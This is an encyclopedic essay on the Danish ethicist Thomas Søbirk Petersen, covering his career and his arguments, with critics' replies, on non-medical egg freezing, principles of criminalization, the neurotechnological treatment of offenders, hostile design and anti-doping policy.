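# Thomas Søbirk Petersen: career and work in applied ethics

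## Career, public roles and medical ethics

Thomas Søbirk Petersen (born 1964) is a Danish philosopher and Professor of Ethics at Roskilde University. He works in applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that assesses particular practices, such as a law, a treatment or a technology. In most of his writing he starts from a widely shared objection, works out which premises it needs, and checks whether they are true, as applied ethicists often do. He tends to find objections to contested practices weaker than the people who raise them think. He has written books on criminalization and on doping in sport, and has more recently turned to the use of artificial intelligence in sentencing.

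### Education, posts and collaborators

Petersen studied philosophy at the University of Copenhagen, where he received a BA in 1991, a master's degree in 1993 and a PhD in 2001, according to his Roskilde University profile. He taught there as an external lecturer from 1993 to 2005, including courses in medical ethics from 2000. He joined Roskilde in 2005, first as a postdoc and then as assistant professor. He became associate professor in 2008, professor with special responsibilities (a Danish rank below full professor) in 2014, and full professor in 2019. In 2021 he received the dr.phil., the higher Danish doctorate, which scholars usually earn well into their careers. He headed Roskilde's department of philosophy and science studies from 2009 to 2012, and was a visitor at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in Oxford from August to December 2009.

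The profile also lists theories of well-being among his interests, especially hedonism, the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. His arguments in applied ethics often depend on who gains well-being from a practice, who loses it, and how much. Philosophie.ch's bibliography page, *Thomas Søbirk Petersen*, includes a more abstract work on well-being, a 2006 article on the "repugnant conclusion". This is the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small and very happy one.

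His closest collaborator is Jesper Ryberg, a philosopher of punishment at Roskilde. In 2007 they edited *Normative Ethics: 5 Questions*, a book of interviews with moral philosophers, and, with Clark Wolf, the essay collection *New Waves in Applied Ethics*. They now jointly manage a research project that runs from September 2025 to August 2030. Sebastian Jon Holmen, a younger Roskilde philosopher, is part of that project and also worked on Petersen's earlier project about the ethics of crime prevention. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a paper by Holmen on one chapter of a book by Petersen. The chapter is about benches and other street furniture designed to keep rough sleepers away.

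Petersen's other regular collaborator is Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political philosopher at Aarhus University. In 2012 they proposed a tax break for people who sign up as organ donors. They defended the idea on several grounds, including welfare and fairness, and responded to the worry that it would exploit the poor.

### Councils and public debate

Petersen has sat on two Danish advisory bodies. His Roskilde University profile dates his membership of the Danish Council on Ethics (Det Etiske Råd) to 2017–2018. The profile also lists the membership without dates, which is probably an old entry that was never removed. He is not on the Council's current roster, which includes appointments as late as 27 June 2026.

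The Council advises parliament, ministers and public authorities, and tries to start public debate. In a 2024 letter appointing a new member, Sophie Løhde, as interior and health minister, described its field as ethical questions about biotechnology and gene technology where these affect people, nature, the environment or food, plus other ethical questions in health care and biomedical research. The Council has no power to make decisions, and its members often disagree. In 2018 a parliamentary committee asked it about the circumcision of boys for non-medical reasons. A large majority opposed a ban, according to the Council's report for 2018–2019 (Det Etiske Råd, 2020), but nine members thought the existing practice ethically wrong, and eight did not think it could clearly be called indefensible. Two wanted a ban until the boy could decide for himself. That autumn the Council also called for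 consistent priority-setting across the whole health service, where scrutiny fell mainly on expensive new hospital drugs.

Since 2013 Petersen has also belonged to the Danish Animal Ethics Council, which advises the government on the ethical treatment of animals. In May 2013 the science ministry gave him its award for research communication.

In 2022, Petersen and the philosopher Morten Dige published a critique of arguments that oppose assisted dying on the grounds that a terminally ill and suffering patient cannot meet the conditions for an autonomous request to die. In August 2023, he gave a talk at the Council on Ethics that Roskilde University lists under the title *Aktiv dødshjælp?* ("Active euthanasia?"). In June 2025, he spoke in a session called *Finurlig videnskab* ("Quirky science") at Folkemødet, the yearly political festival on the island of Bornholm. The university recorded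 six items of press coverage between October and early December 2025.

### Egg freezing and the individualisation argument

Non-medical egg freezing means freezing a healthy woman's eggs so that she can try to have children later. Hardly anyone objects when doctors use the same procedure for women about to undergo cancer treatment that may damage their eggs. But the non-medical use has drawn considerable criticism, especially since freezing techniques improved and employers such as Apple and Facebook began to pay for it. The distinction between the two uses is not always clear, because a woman may freeze her eggs at 25 to gain time and need them at 30 because she has fallen ill.

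One line of criticism concerns who ought to be solving the problem. Women find it hard to combine a career with children because of long hours, unequal pay, poor parental leave and expensive childcare. These are social problems, the critic says, and they call for social reform; egg freezing has each woman deal with them privately, at her own expense and in her own body. Petersen (2021), in *Arguments on thin ice*, calls this the individualisation argument and reconstructs it roughly as follows:

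- Premise 1: Letting individuals use a technology to cope with a social problem is morally wrong if its use somehow works against a social solution to that problem.
- Premise 2: When individuals use non-medical egg freezing, this works against a social solution.
- Conclusion: It is morally wrong for individuals to use non-medical egg freezing.

Premise 1 is about *letting* people use a technology, while the conclusion is about people *using* it. These are different claims, since a legislator might do wrong by permitting something that no single user does wrong by choosing. The difference will matter to the question of whether anybody holds the argument.

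Petersen distinguishes three versions of the inequality objection to egg freezing. On the non-address view, which he attributes to the anthropologists Lynn Morgan and Janelle Taylor and to the ethicist Karey Harwood, egg freezing leaves the causes of inequality as they were. On the distraction view, which he finds in Angel Petropanagos and her co-authors, it draws attention and effort away from reform. The further oppression view, which he also finds in Harwood, is the harshest. It holds that egg freezing makes things worse for women who are already badly off, for instance because they can't pay for it. Harwood's chapter, *Egg Freezing and the Feminist Quest for Equality in the Workplace*, addresses the defence that egg freezing could work as "reproductive affirmative action" by giving women more time for education and a career. She replies that this defence relies on a fiction of planning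 and control.

Petersen first objects that the three views are offered without evidence. If freezing her eggs makes it easier for a woman to have both a career and a family, it already makes her a little more equal to her male colleagues, so it is not obvious that the technology does nothing about inequality. Debate about egg freezing also tends to draw attention to the unfairness of the labour market rather than distract from it, and women's position at work has improved over the same thirty years or so in which egg freezing became possible. As for oppression, poorer women may also get access if a welfare state or an employer pays.

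He also doubts that the labour market is the main reason women freeze their eggs. He cites a 2018 study by the anthropologist Marcia Inhorn and colleagues, in which only 1% of respondents gave better opportunities in the labour market as their reason. The women mostly froze their eggs because they lacked a suitable partner, a problem that free childcare and longer leave would not solve.

Petersen thinks Premise 1 would be false even if the critics were right about the facts. He imagines a case in which egg freezing lets 1,000 people a year have a child but also distracts from reform, so that a fair labour market arrives in thirty years and one week instead of thirty years. He says it is not obvious that avoiding the week's delay would be better if it kept 30,000 people from becoming parents. He argues similarly about oppression, saying that a slight harm to a handful of women may weigh less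 than the well-being of a thousand new parents.

The case does refute Premise 1 as written, because a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that anything that "somehow" works against reform is wrong. It shows less about egg freezing, because the result depends heavily on the delay being only a week. In a country with a million working women, a week's delay means a million extra woman-weeks in an unfair labour market, or about 33 for each of the 30,000 parents. A five-year delay would mean roughly 167 woman-years per parent, which is a very different trade-off. A critic could therefore adopt a weaker Premise 1, on which it is wrong to let people use a technology that sets reform back substantially. Premise 2 would then have to be that egg freezing causes a substantial setback, and critics have even less evidence for that. The burden of proof still seems to lie with the critics,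 as Petersen argued.

 That is, anyone who wants to condemn the practice still has to show that it holds reform back.

Petersen also argues that equal pay and affordable childcare may be decades away, or may never come. If egg freezing doesn't delay these reforms, refusing it to women now makes them wait for changes that will come too late for them. He proposes letting informed women freeze their eggs, provided the procedure is safe, while also fighting for a fairer labour market. He answers the objection that a society can't do both by saying that nobody has shown that women who freeze their eggs care less about reform.

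The *Journal of Medical Ethics* printed three commentaries. In the most searching, *Individual Solutions to Social Problems* (2021), the Norwegian philosopher Ole Martin Moen agrees that the non-address view is weak, since nobody opposes plaster casts because they do nothing about osteoporosis in society. On distraction, Moen thinks Petersen answers the wrong question. Critics oppose the practice of egg freezing, so pointing out that the *discussion* of it draws attention to the labour market doesn't answer them. A woman who would otherwise have protested may freeze her eggs, find her situation bearable and stay quiet. Moen doesn't count this against the practice, though, since almost any improvement in people's lives makes protest less urgent. The thirty years of progress show only that egg freezing and reform can coexist, because too much else changed over the period to infer an effect.

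Moen's main objection depends on whether egg freezing is an absolute or a positional good. An absolute good benefits its owner whatever other people have, while a positional good benefits its owner only relative to others, as when one job applicant gets ahead of another. If egg freezing is mainly positional, each woman has a reason to use it to keep up, most women end up having to, and they are collectively little better off than if work had been easier to combine with children. Women with the fewest resources would probably do worst. Petersen offers public funding as a remedy for unequal access, but Moen thinks the state should tax positional goods, not subsidise them.

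This is a serious problem for Petersen, who grants in a footnote that a partial solution might be objectionable if it ensured that the full solution never came. Moen describes how that could happen without anyone intending it. The 1% figure helps Petersen somewhat, since time to find a partner looks more like an absolute good than a positional one. But a woman who freezes her eggs because she has no partner may still postpone having children, and her employer may come to expect the same of her colleagues. The survey of motives does not show whether this happens on any significant scale.

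In *Discussing social hierarchies and the importance of genetic ties*, the ethicist Seppe Segers (2021) welcomed both the analysis and the call for evidence, with minor reservations. He pointed out that the same argument appears elsewhere in the ethics of assisted reproduction, for instance in debates about artificial wombs. Petersen had also noticed the pattern, and has criticised similar reasoning about drugs that improve concentration in healthy people and about private charity as a response to global poverty.

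Lisa Campo-Engelstein, a bioethicist in Texas, objected in *Disentangling the individualisation argument against non-medical egg freezing from feminist critiques* (2021) that the scholars Petersen cites do not hold the view he criticises. Campo-Engelstein reads them as holding that egg freezing is an individualistic and morally problematic answer to a social problem, but not that women should refrain from it. Petropanagos even says that individual women may benefit. Campo-Engelstein reconstructs the argument differently: people present egg freezing as a cure-all for gender inequality, but it cannot bring equality alone and may impede social solutions, so society should combine technology with social reform and be careful how it portrays and uses the technology.

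She seems to be right about the texts. In the passages Petersen quotes, Harwood writes that egg freezing "may leave" the work of reform untouched and that it is appropriate to question its role, which is weaker than telling women not to use it. The shift from *letting* to *using* is a problem here because the critics largely object to what employers and societies do. But the milder argument still includes the claim that egg freezing may impede social solutions, so Petersen's request for evidence still applies. He could also mostly accept its conclusion, since he wants both reform and access.

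Petersen replied in the journal's next issue with a two-page paper, *Non-medical egg freezing and individualisation arguments*. He acknowledged that the commentators had supported some of his results and criticised others, and gave priority to two of Moen's objections, which he considered the most important.

Some of the evidence Petersen asked for comes from interviews. In *Being useful, I think it's the result of a sick society*, a study of women freezing their eggs in Spain, some women say that freezing gives them peace but leaves the wider problems unsolved. They want better parental leave, more support for single mothers and more involvement from men. These interviews count against a simple version of the distraction view, that women who freeze their eggs stop caring about politics, but they don't show whether these women are less likely to act on what they want. De Proost, Coene and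 colleagues, who built on Petersen's paper in their own research on women's experiences, concluded that ethicists should pay more attention to how women themselves reason morally about the choice.

*The illusion of empowerment*, an article on the marketing of women's health, repeats the complaint that egg freezing turns structural inequality into an individual biological challenge. It also cites figures that 11% of women return to use their eggs and 28% of those have a live birth, which is about three births for every hundred women who freeze their eggs. This understates the benefit, since some women conceive without their frozen eggs and others have yet to come back for them. But it matters for Petersen's invented case, which includes the new parents but omits the women who pay for and undergo the procedure and never have a child from it.

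Moen's worry about competition is most pressing where the employer pays for egg freezing, because the employer also gains if women put off having children. Petersen returned to that case with his colleague Rune Klingenberg Hansen in *Company sponsored egg freezing, an offer you can't refuse?* (2022), where they examined how such an offer affects women's autonomy.

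## Criminal law and the treatment of offenders

In *Why Criminalize?*, Petersen (2019) asks which moral principles should guide the state in deciding which acts to make crimes. Nearly everyone agrees that murder and rape should be crimes, but people disagree about euthanasia, prostitution, cannabis and sex between half-siblings. Petersen mostly uses particular acts to test the principles. If a principle gave the state no reason to prohibit slavery, for example, that would count heavily against it.

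Petersen points out that penal institutions hold about 11 million people worldwide, and that the United States spent $261 billion on police, courts and prisons in 2010. Punishment also affects prisoners' families, and a criminal record makes it hard to find work.

### Five principles of criminalization

The book criticises five principles. Roughly, each says that the state has a reason to prohibit an act under a certain condition:

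- Harm principle: the act harms other people.
- Legal paternalism: the act harms the person who does it.
- Offense principle: the act causes other people serious disgust, shame or similar distress.
- Legal moralism: the act is morally wrong, even if it harms and offends nobody.
- Dignity principle: the act violates human dignity, for instance by treating a person merely as a tool.

Petersen thinks that the harm principle and legal paternalism are redundant, because a general moral theory can serve the same purpose. He also thinks that the offense principle reduces to the harm principle. This is clearest if hedonism is true, because disgust is unpleasant and would then be a small harm that makes a life go slightly worse.

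Petersen thinks some versions of legal moralism depend on speculative and mistaken claims about society. The best-known version comes from the British judge Patrick Devlin, who argued that a society may disintegrate if it stops enforcing its shared morality. Other versions face what Petersen calls the criminological levelling-down challenge. The term comes from debates about equality, where a policy "levels down" if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Punishing a harmless wrong would presumably do the same.

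Defenders of the dignity principle appeal to the case of a happy slave. Slavery does not obviously make a contented slave worse off, yet it should surely be a crime. Petersen discusses the case at length but still concludes that dignity principles rest on unacceptable assumptions or have implausible implications.

### Worse off than what?

Petersen takes harming someone to mean making that person worse off in terms of well-being. This raises the question "worse off than what?", which he calls the baseline problem. He wrote about it in *Being Worse Off: But in Comparison with What?* (2014) and revised the argument for his chapter *Harm and Criminalization* (2020).

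Suppose Bo steals 1,000 kroner from Anna's bag on a train platform. If he hadn't, a second pickpocket would have stolen the same sum a minute later. Did Bo harm Anna?

A *temporal baseline* compares Anna after the theft with Anna before it. She has lost 1,000 kroner, so Bo harmed her, which seems right. But this baseline fails in other cases. The Danish philosopher Nils Holtug imagines someone whose pain is about to fade when another person acts to prolong it. The victim is no worse off than before, but has clearly been harmed. A child whose parents deliberately cause it to be born blind has also been harmed, though it was never better off.

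A *baseline from mankind* compares Anna with what is normal for human beings. If Anna is rich, she is still far above normal after the theft, so this baseline implies that Bo did not harm her, which is hard to believe. A meteor that injured everyone on Earth might also lower what counts as normal, in which case the baseline could fail to count the injuries as harm.

Petersen prefers a *counterfactual baseline*, on which Bo harms Anna if and only if his act leaves her worse off than she would have been in the closest possible world (roughly, the one most like the actual world) where he did not do it. This gives the right result for the prolonged pain and for ordinary thefts from the rich. But it implies that Bo did not harm Anna by taking the money, because she would have lost it anyway. It also implies that someone who breaks one of your fingers does not harm you if somebody else would otherwise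 have broken all ten. Petersen grants that the counterfactual baseline has problematic implications, but thinks it does better than the alternatives.

Anna's case is a bigger problem for the definition of harm than for the criminal law. Laws prohibit types of acts, as Petersen notes, and theft generally makes people worse off. His own example is a reckless driver who breaks the leg of a man heading to the airport, so that the man misses a plane that crashes. All things considered, the driver left the man better off, but reckless driving should still be a crime.

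The counterfactual baseline also counts too many things as harms. Suppose you give 5% of your salary to charity and would otherwise have given 6%. Someone is worse off than they would have been, so you have harmed them. Defenders of the harm principle, such as the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, avoid such results by counting only *wrongful* harms. Petersen thinks that this makes the principle unnecessary. His argument can be put as follows:

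- Premise 1: On the best account of harm, people harm each other through many perfectly innocent acts and omissions.
- Premise 2: To leave these out, defenders of the harm principle have to count only wrongful harms.
- Premise 3: They need a general moral theory to tell them which harms are wrongful.
- Premise 4: Such a theory can determine by itself which acts the state should criminalize.
- Conclusion: The harm principle is redundant.

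Premise 1 is plausible as stated, although Petersen went further in 2014 and said that practically all acts and omissions are harmful. (Lifting a finger from a keyboard usually leaves nobody worse off.)

Premise 2 is more doubtful. As Petersen acknowledges, in John Stuart Mill's original version preventing harm is necessary but not sufficient for state interference. Mill could therefore say that the less generous donor causes harm, but that a law against it would do more harm than good. He would not have to call the harm wrongful or innocent, and his principle would still rule out bans that prevent no harm.

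Premise 4 also has a problem. Many moral theories hold that some harmless acts are wrong, such as secretly breaking a promise to someone who has died. On these theories, "wrongful" covers more acts than "wrongfully harmful", so harm is still relevant to deciding which wrongs the law should address. Petersen could reply that a complete moral theory would settle that as well, but then every special principle for the criminal law would be redundant, including one derived from utilitarianism. He might accept this, since he wants people to turn to general moral theories. However, members of a parliament hold different moral theories, and may be able to agree on the harm principle without agreeing on what justifies it.

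### The utilitarian principle

In *A Soft Defense of a Utilitarian Principle of Criminalization* (2020), Petersen defends the view that, roughly, the state ought to criminalize a type of conduct if and only if doing so maximizes well-being. He prefers "well-being" to "utility" because "utility" could cover anything from autonomy to tennis balls. Since the principle concerns the effects of the ban, a harmful act might stay legal because policing it would do more damage.

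Petersen argues against non-consequentialists, who believe in moral constraints. These are rules that we may not break for a better outcome, or may break only for a much better one. He sets aside the view that the consequences of criminalization do not matter at all, on the grounds that a ban might conceivably start a world war.

The standard objection is that the principle could require the state to punish people who have done nothing wrong. For example, if a large majority hated a small group's harmless religious ritual enough, banning it might increase total well-being, and the state would then be obliged to do so.

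A utilitarian can reply that such cases are rarer than they seem, because the calculation has to include the suffering of prisoners and their families, the lost freedom and the money that could have gone to hospitals. Most bans on harmless conduct would probably fail this test. A critic can still imagine a ban that passes, but then relies on the intuition that the ban would be wrong. Petersen is sceptical of such intuitions. He cites research suggesting that they vary with culture and gender, and even with smells and hand-washing, and adds that many past intuitions about women and people of colour proved to be immoral.

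His two main critics are Douglas Husak, an American philosopher of criminal law, and Victor Tadros, a British one. Tadros objects that enough trivial benefits could outweigh a terrible loss, so that it might be right to let one person die to spare a vast number of people a headache. Petersen draws on the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who compares this with driving. Societies allow people to drive for convenience, although some will die as a result, and most of us think this is fine. Norcross examined eight possible differences between the two cases and found none that would make it wrong to let one person die to prevent the headaches but right to allow driving.

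This is a good answer to Tadros, but it helps less with the ritual. Most people who face the risks of traffic also benefit from it, while the worshippers would bear nearly the whole burden of a ban that benefits other people. Petersen's scepticism about intuitions is also a problem for his own arguments. He rejects rival principles partly because of their implausible implications, and he needs intuitions to judge which ones are implausible.

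Petersen also gives a positive reason for the utilitarian principle, based on what he calls the Counterproductive Criminalization Principle. Under this principle, roughly, the state should not criminalize a clearly wrong type of conduct if doing so makes that conduct more common. He mentions a study of pregnant women who used drugs. When the state criminalized their drug use, fear and stigma kept some of them away from health care, and drug use during pregnancy increased. According to Petersen, the utilitarian principle is consistent with the Counterproductive Criminalization Principle, but non-consequentialist theories are not.

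The claim about non-consequentialists seems too strong. A constraint forbids certain acts, but a state that leaves drug use legal does not necessarily violate anyone's rights. Only the view that the state has a duty to criminalize wrongdoing, whatever the consequences, clearly conflicts with the principle. Petersen also notes that his own view is always consistent with the principle if "wrong" means failing to maximize well-being. On another definition of wrongness, a law could make wrongdoing more common and still increase well-being, and a utilitarian would then have to support it. The defence mostly succeeds in showing that the usual objections are not decisive.

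### Treating offenders' brains

Some philosophers combine a utilitarian view of what should be a crime with retributivism about punishment, the view that punishment is justified because, and to the degree that, the offender deserves it. Neurotechnological treatment, which uses drugs or other interventions in the brain to try to reduce an offender's risk of reoffending, raises difficulties for both views. A state might offer such treatment in return for early release.

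Prisoners may find it hard to refuse treatment if accepting it means they can go home. The Norwegian philosopher Lene Bomann-Larsen thinks they can still give informed consent, but that consent justifies the treatment only if the state's offer was appropriate. To be appropriate, on her view, the offer must be for treatment that targets the behaviour behind the conviction. The state could offer a man convicted of assault a drug that reduces violent impulses, but could not make his release depend on treatment for an unrelated trait.

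Ryberg and Petersen replied that Bomann-Larsen's account of offers gives this restriction little support, and that the restriction would not follow even if the account were correct.

A burglar who steals to pay for heroin shows why the restriction is awkward. The conviction is for burglary, but treating the addiction may do most to prevent the next one, and the burglar may well want the treatment. If the state may not offer it, he simply stays in prison, and it is hard to see how this protects him. (One could say that addiction is part of the behaviour behind the conviction, but then the restriction rules out much less.)

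Bomann-Larsen's position still has some appeal. A state that offers thieves early release for becoming generally more docile is using a conviction as an excuse to change people in ways that have little to do with theft. It is also moving towards detaining people for what they might do, an issue that also arises with algorithms in sentencing. And if the original sentence was too long, the offer isn't generous, because the state is asking for something in return for freedom it already owed the prisoner. *The Neurocorrective Offer and Manipulative Pressure* (2025), which PhilPeople lists among Holmen's papers, suggests that such offers sometimes put manipulative pressure on offenders.

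Petersen has also criticised the view that treatment must always be in the offender's best interests. He argues that someone who accepts imprisonment, even though it harms offenders, cannot consistently reject a treatment merely because it harms them.

A critic could answer that doctors have duties to their patients that judges and prison guards do not. A retributivist could add that prison is deserved, while a drug's side effects are just extra harm. The retributivist's reply is weaker when treatment replaces part of the sentence, because the state could count the side effects towards the punishment. The baseline problem also arises here, because a drug that causes weight gain and fatigue is worse for a prisoner than living free without it, but may be much better than three more years in a cell. "Best interests" therefore gives little guidance unless the alternative is specified.

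In 2017, Petersen and Kristian Kragh also discussed the "freedom of thought" objection to *forcing* violent offenders to have treatment. According to this objection, the state may restrict where offenders go but must not interfere with how they think. The objection has force because people tend to see their thoughts as more fully their own than their movements. But it is not enough to show that treatment affects thinking, because years in prison do that too. Some treatments might even give offenders more control, for example by weakening sudden rages that make it hard to think at all.

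In a related objection based on respect, the legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw argues that mandatory brain interventions aimed at offenders' values portray offenders as people nobody needs to listen to. Holmen has criticised this argument, but it does identify a difference between a drug and a rehabilitation course, which is that only the course gives offenders reasons they can reject.

### Benches, spikes and rough sleepers

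Situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce opportunities for crime by changing places rather than people, raises similar worries. In *Ethics and Situational Crime Prevention*, Petersen (2025) examines gated communities, speed-control devices and the exclusion of people with criminal records from jobs and housing. Petersen stresses that a measure can prevent crime and still be wrong, because it harms more people than it benefits or violates the right to free movement.

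The third chapter, "Hostile design: Four moral objections", is probably the most provocative. Hostile design includes tilted benches, ground spikes and steam vents that make it difficult to sleep or sit in a place. *Situational crime prevention or getting to the root causes of crime?* (2025), a chapter in a collection Petersen edited with Holmen and Ryberg, also counts unpleasant music and noise as hostile design. Petersen argues that there are good reasons to use hostile design against begging, loitering and rough sleeping, and that four of the most prominent objections fail.

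One of the four objections is that hostile design does not treat people as rational agents. A police officer who tells a man not to sleep in a doorway gives him something to consider, and he can argue back, whereas a row of spikes makes him leave. But locked doors also keep people out without giving them a reason, and hardly anyone thinks that locks are disrespectful. The objection therefore needs some other difference between hostile design and locks, perhaps that the owner of a house may keep strangers out while a public bench is there for everyone.

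The book's next chapter discusses the resource diversion argument, the worry that money spent on spikes could have paid for something better, such as housing. This resembles the complaint that egg freezing distracts from reform of the labour market, and it raises the same question about evidence, since a council that saves money on benches will not necessarily spend it on the homeless.

The philosopher Robert Rosenberger is perhaps the most influential critic of hostile design. In *Intuitions, intentions, and the moral wrongness of hostile design*, Holmen and Petersen (2025) object that he relies too heavily on moral intuitions and leaves the role of intentions unclear. That role is hard to settle because one town may install a bench with a middle armrest to help elderly people stand up, and another may install it to keep rough sleepers away, but nobody can lie down on it in either town.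 Holmen and Petersen also say that Rosenberger does not make clear how serious the wrong is, so it is hard to know when other considerations could outweigh it. They conclude that a robust case against hostile design needs more work, without claiming that hostile design is acceptable.

In *Should Hostile Design Be Used To Prevent Begging, Loitering, and Rough Sleeping?*, Holmen (2025) calls the book excellent but is more critical of Petersen's own chapter. He argues that practical problems make Petersen's three arguments for hostile design much less persuasive. He also thinks that the rationality objection has a more robust version, which Petersen's criticism does not defeat so easily.

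Holmen's doubts about the arguments in favour of spikes may matter more. Spikes make life harder for people who already have very little, so their defenders have to show what good they do, and refuting four objections cannot show that. If a rough sleeper just moves to the next street, the harm there largely cancels the benefit to the first street, and the sleeper has had a worse night. That would count against the spikes on Petersen's own utilitarian approach.

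It also matters whether begging and rough sleeping should be crimes. FEANTSA (2024), a European federation of organisations that work with homeless people, reports that Denmark banned certain ways of sleeping in public in 2017 and introduced harsher punishments for begging. Danish media called the rules "Roma laws". A tilted bench may help to prevent sleeping that is now a crime, but if the law should never have prohibited sleeping there, crime prevention is a weak reason for installing the bench.

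## Doping, brain stimulation and fairness in sport

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) dates from 1999 and keeps a list of banned substances and methods. To be listed, a substance or method must meet two of three criteria: it enhances or could enhance performance, it poses an actual or potential health risk, or it violates "the spirit of sport". Athletes are responsible for any banned substance that testers find in their bodies, however it got there.

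Petersen thinks WADA justifies these rules poorly. In *Doping in Sport: A Defence* (2020), he complains of "tunnel vision" in a debate where everyone with public airtime condemns doping. The book has chapters on health, the spirit of sport, role models, coercion, fair competition and the wish for a doping-free sport. Petersen, who has won more than 20 Danish tennis championships, proposes a "third way" in anti-doping policy. According to the publisher, it would allow athletes to use substances and methods now on WADA's list. In an admiring review, *Untimely thoughts to be buried for a while*, Erkki Vettenniemi notes that several other scholars had already reached much the same conclusions.

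### What the third way would permit

The publisher does not name these substances, but Petersen had named some eight years earlier. In *Drop sportens ånd, fokuser på atleternes sundhed og frigiv EPO!* ("Drop the spirit of sport, focus on athletes' health and legalise EPO!"), Petersen (2012) argued that WADA should ban a substance only if it carries a risk of serious harm to health. He would keep the ban on anabolic steroids and amphetamine, which he considers dangerous even in small amounts, but lift it for EPO, a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles.

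Petersen would still limit how much EPO athletes could take, because too many red blood cells thicken the blood and can cause clots. He would keep testing for high red cell levels, modelled on a rule in professional cycling that suspended riders for two weeks if red cells made up 50% of their blood volume.

He gives three reasons for legalising EPO. Doctors have said that the right dose is harmless and may help riders recover during a long race. Fewer athletes would be punished, which would save money on tests and court cases. EPO is also cheap, at about $150 a month by his figures, while a legal pressure chamber that also raises the red cell count costs $50,000.

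The price comparison is less decisive than it looks. EPO would cost each athlete $18,000 over a ten-year career, so three athletes sharing a chamber would pay slightly less than three taking EPO, even without counting doctors' fees. But EPO would certainly be cheaper for a lone athlete without a rich federation. It is also hard to see why a sport should allow one way of raising the red cell count and forbid another if both are equally safe.

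Petersen would drop the other two criteria, the spirit of sport and performance enhancement. WADA lists eleven values under the spirit of sport, including health, courage and respect for rules, but does not explain how to weigh them against each other. Running a marathon, for example, is probably unhealthy but takes courage, and nobody proposes to ban it. To challenge the performance criterion, he imagines a gene therapy that makes people immune to malaria and incidentally improves their endurance. WADA could deny it to athletes under its criteria even if it had no serious side effects.

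He accepts that his criterion is difficult to apply, because somebody has to find out how harmful each substance is and decide how much risk athletes may take. But WADA already faces both problems.

Petersen's criticism of individual doping cases is less consistent. In March 2024 the tennis player Jannik Sinner twice tested positive for traces of the steroid clostebol. His physiotherapist had treated a cut finger with a spray containing the steroid and then massaged him. WADA accepted this explanation, but Sinner still received a three-month ban in 2025. In *Jannik Sinner*, Petersen (2025) argued that the amount was too small to improve Sinner's performance or endanger his health, so the case did not meet two of WADA's three criteria.

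But the criteria determine which substances go on the list, and they need not be met again in every case. Petersen makes a similar point about criminal law, where reckless driving should be a crime even if one reckless driver happens to do some good. He is more convincing when he says that it is unfair to hold athletes responsible for what other people put into their bodies, and that findings below a minimum amount should not count. Setting a minimum is difficult, though, because a trace may also be left over from a much larger dose.

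### The role-model argument

Many people who would let adults take risks with their own health still worry about the children who admire them. Brian Mikkelsen, a Danish politician and former vice-president of WADA, wrote that young people need decent heroes to look up to, not "medicated machines". Petersen (2010), in *Good Athlete*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

- Premise 1: If role models such as celebrity athletes do something that will inspire some people, especially young people, to harm their own health, the authorities should ban it.
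- Premise 2: If the authorities do not ban performance-enhancing drugs, athletes who use them will inspire young people to use them in harmful ways.
- Conclusion: The authorities should ban athletes from using performance-enhancing drugs.

The conclusion applies to all athletes, including those, such as curlers, who presumably have few teenage imitators. Petersen accepts this because any line between celebrities and other athletes would be arbitrary.

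Petersen finds two empirical problems in Premise 2. The first is a lack of evidence that young people would copy athletes' drug use. They may copy a footballer's haircut, but most don't copy his training or diet, and few copied the boxer Mike Tyson when he bit an opponent's ear. Petersen concludes that the missing evidence makes the argument inconclusive, though later research might still find a strong causal link.

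The second problem is that copying need not be harmful. Some drugs on WADA's list are safe if doctors prescribe and monitor them, he says, so people between 18 and 21 might use them without harm. This objection is weaker, because Petersen assumes that under-18s should not be allowed these drugs, so a 15-year-old who copied a cyclist would have to get EPO without a doctor. Defenders of the ban also don't need to show that copying is always harmful, only that enough young people would be harmed.

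Premise 1 is too demanding in any case. An athlete who drops out of university may inspire others to do the same, and nobody thinks that the authorities should stop him. A defender could restrict the premise to *immoral* behaviour, but would then have to explain why doping is immoral. If the answer is that doping leads young people to harm themselves, the argument depends again on the empirical claims in Premise 2. Petersen adds that societies let adults drink and smoke, although young people who grow up around drinkers and smokers are more likely to take up these habits.

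Petersen does not accept every objection to the argument. Some critics say that athletes never agreed to be role models, but he replies that people become role models whether they like it or not, so the lack of consent is irrelevant.

A defender could still fall back on the claim that WADA should ban drugs that are dangerous even under medical supervision. Petersen suggests this revision himself, and it would produce much the same list of banned drugs as his own health criterion.

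### Four versions of the fairness argument

Neuro-doping means using brain stimulation, such as a weak electric current through the scalp, to improve athletic performance. The main method is transcranial direct-current stimulation, or tDCS. Petersen (2021), in *Sport, Neuro-Doping and Ethics*, reported that WADA was discussing whether to put it on the list. The current seems to carry little health risk in ordinary use, so the case for a ban depends more on fairness:

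- Premise 1: Sports authorities should not legalise a method if this would give some athletes an unfair advantage over others.
- Premise 2: Legalising neuro-doping would give some athletes an unfair advantage over others.
- Conclusion: Sports authorities should not legalise neuro-doping.

Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen examined four versions of this objection in *Neuro-doping and fairness* (2021) and concluded that none is a convincing objection of principle. The versions give different reasons for thinking that legalisation would be in some way unfair, and some are weaker than others.

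The first is that athletes who use neuro-doping would have a better chance of winning than those who do not. But if the method is legal, an athlete who goes without it has usually chosen to, much like one who decides not to train at altitude. The exception is an athlete who tries it and does not benefit.

The philosopher Andrea Lavazza took up that case in the journal *Bioethics*, arguing that fairness requires compensation for athletes who cannot benefit from methods such as tDCS. *Can Neuromodulation also Enhance Social Inequality?* more broadly considers whether the state could act as a "balancer" if it does not ban brain stimulation altogether. In *Doping, fairness, and unequal responsiveness*, Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021) replied that compensation would be unworkable. They also called the principle behind it incoherent, because Lavazza does not propose compensating athletes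 for their unequal responses to mental training and food supplements.

The practical objection is convincing, because an athlete could gain from pretending not to respond to stimulation, and officials would have to estimate how fast he would have run if he had responded. The charge of incoherence is less convincing. Lavazza could reply that the athletic talent sport is meant to reward includes responding well to training but not to an electric current. He would then need to explain what sport is meant to reward, but without that explanation his theory is incomplete rather than inconsistent.

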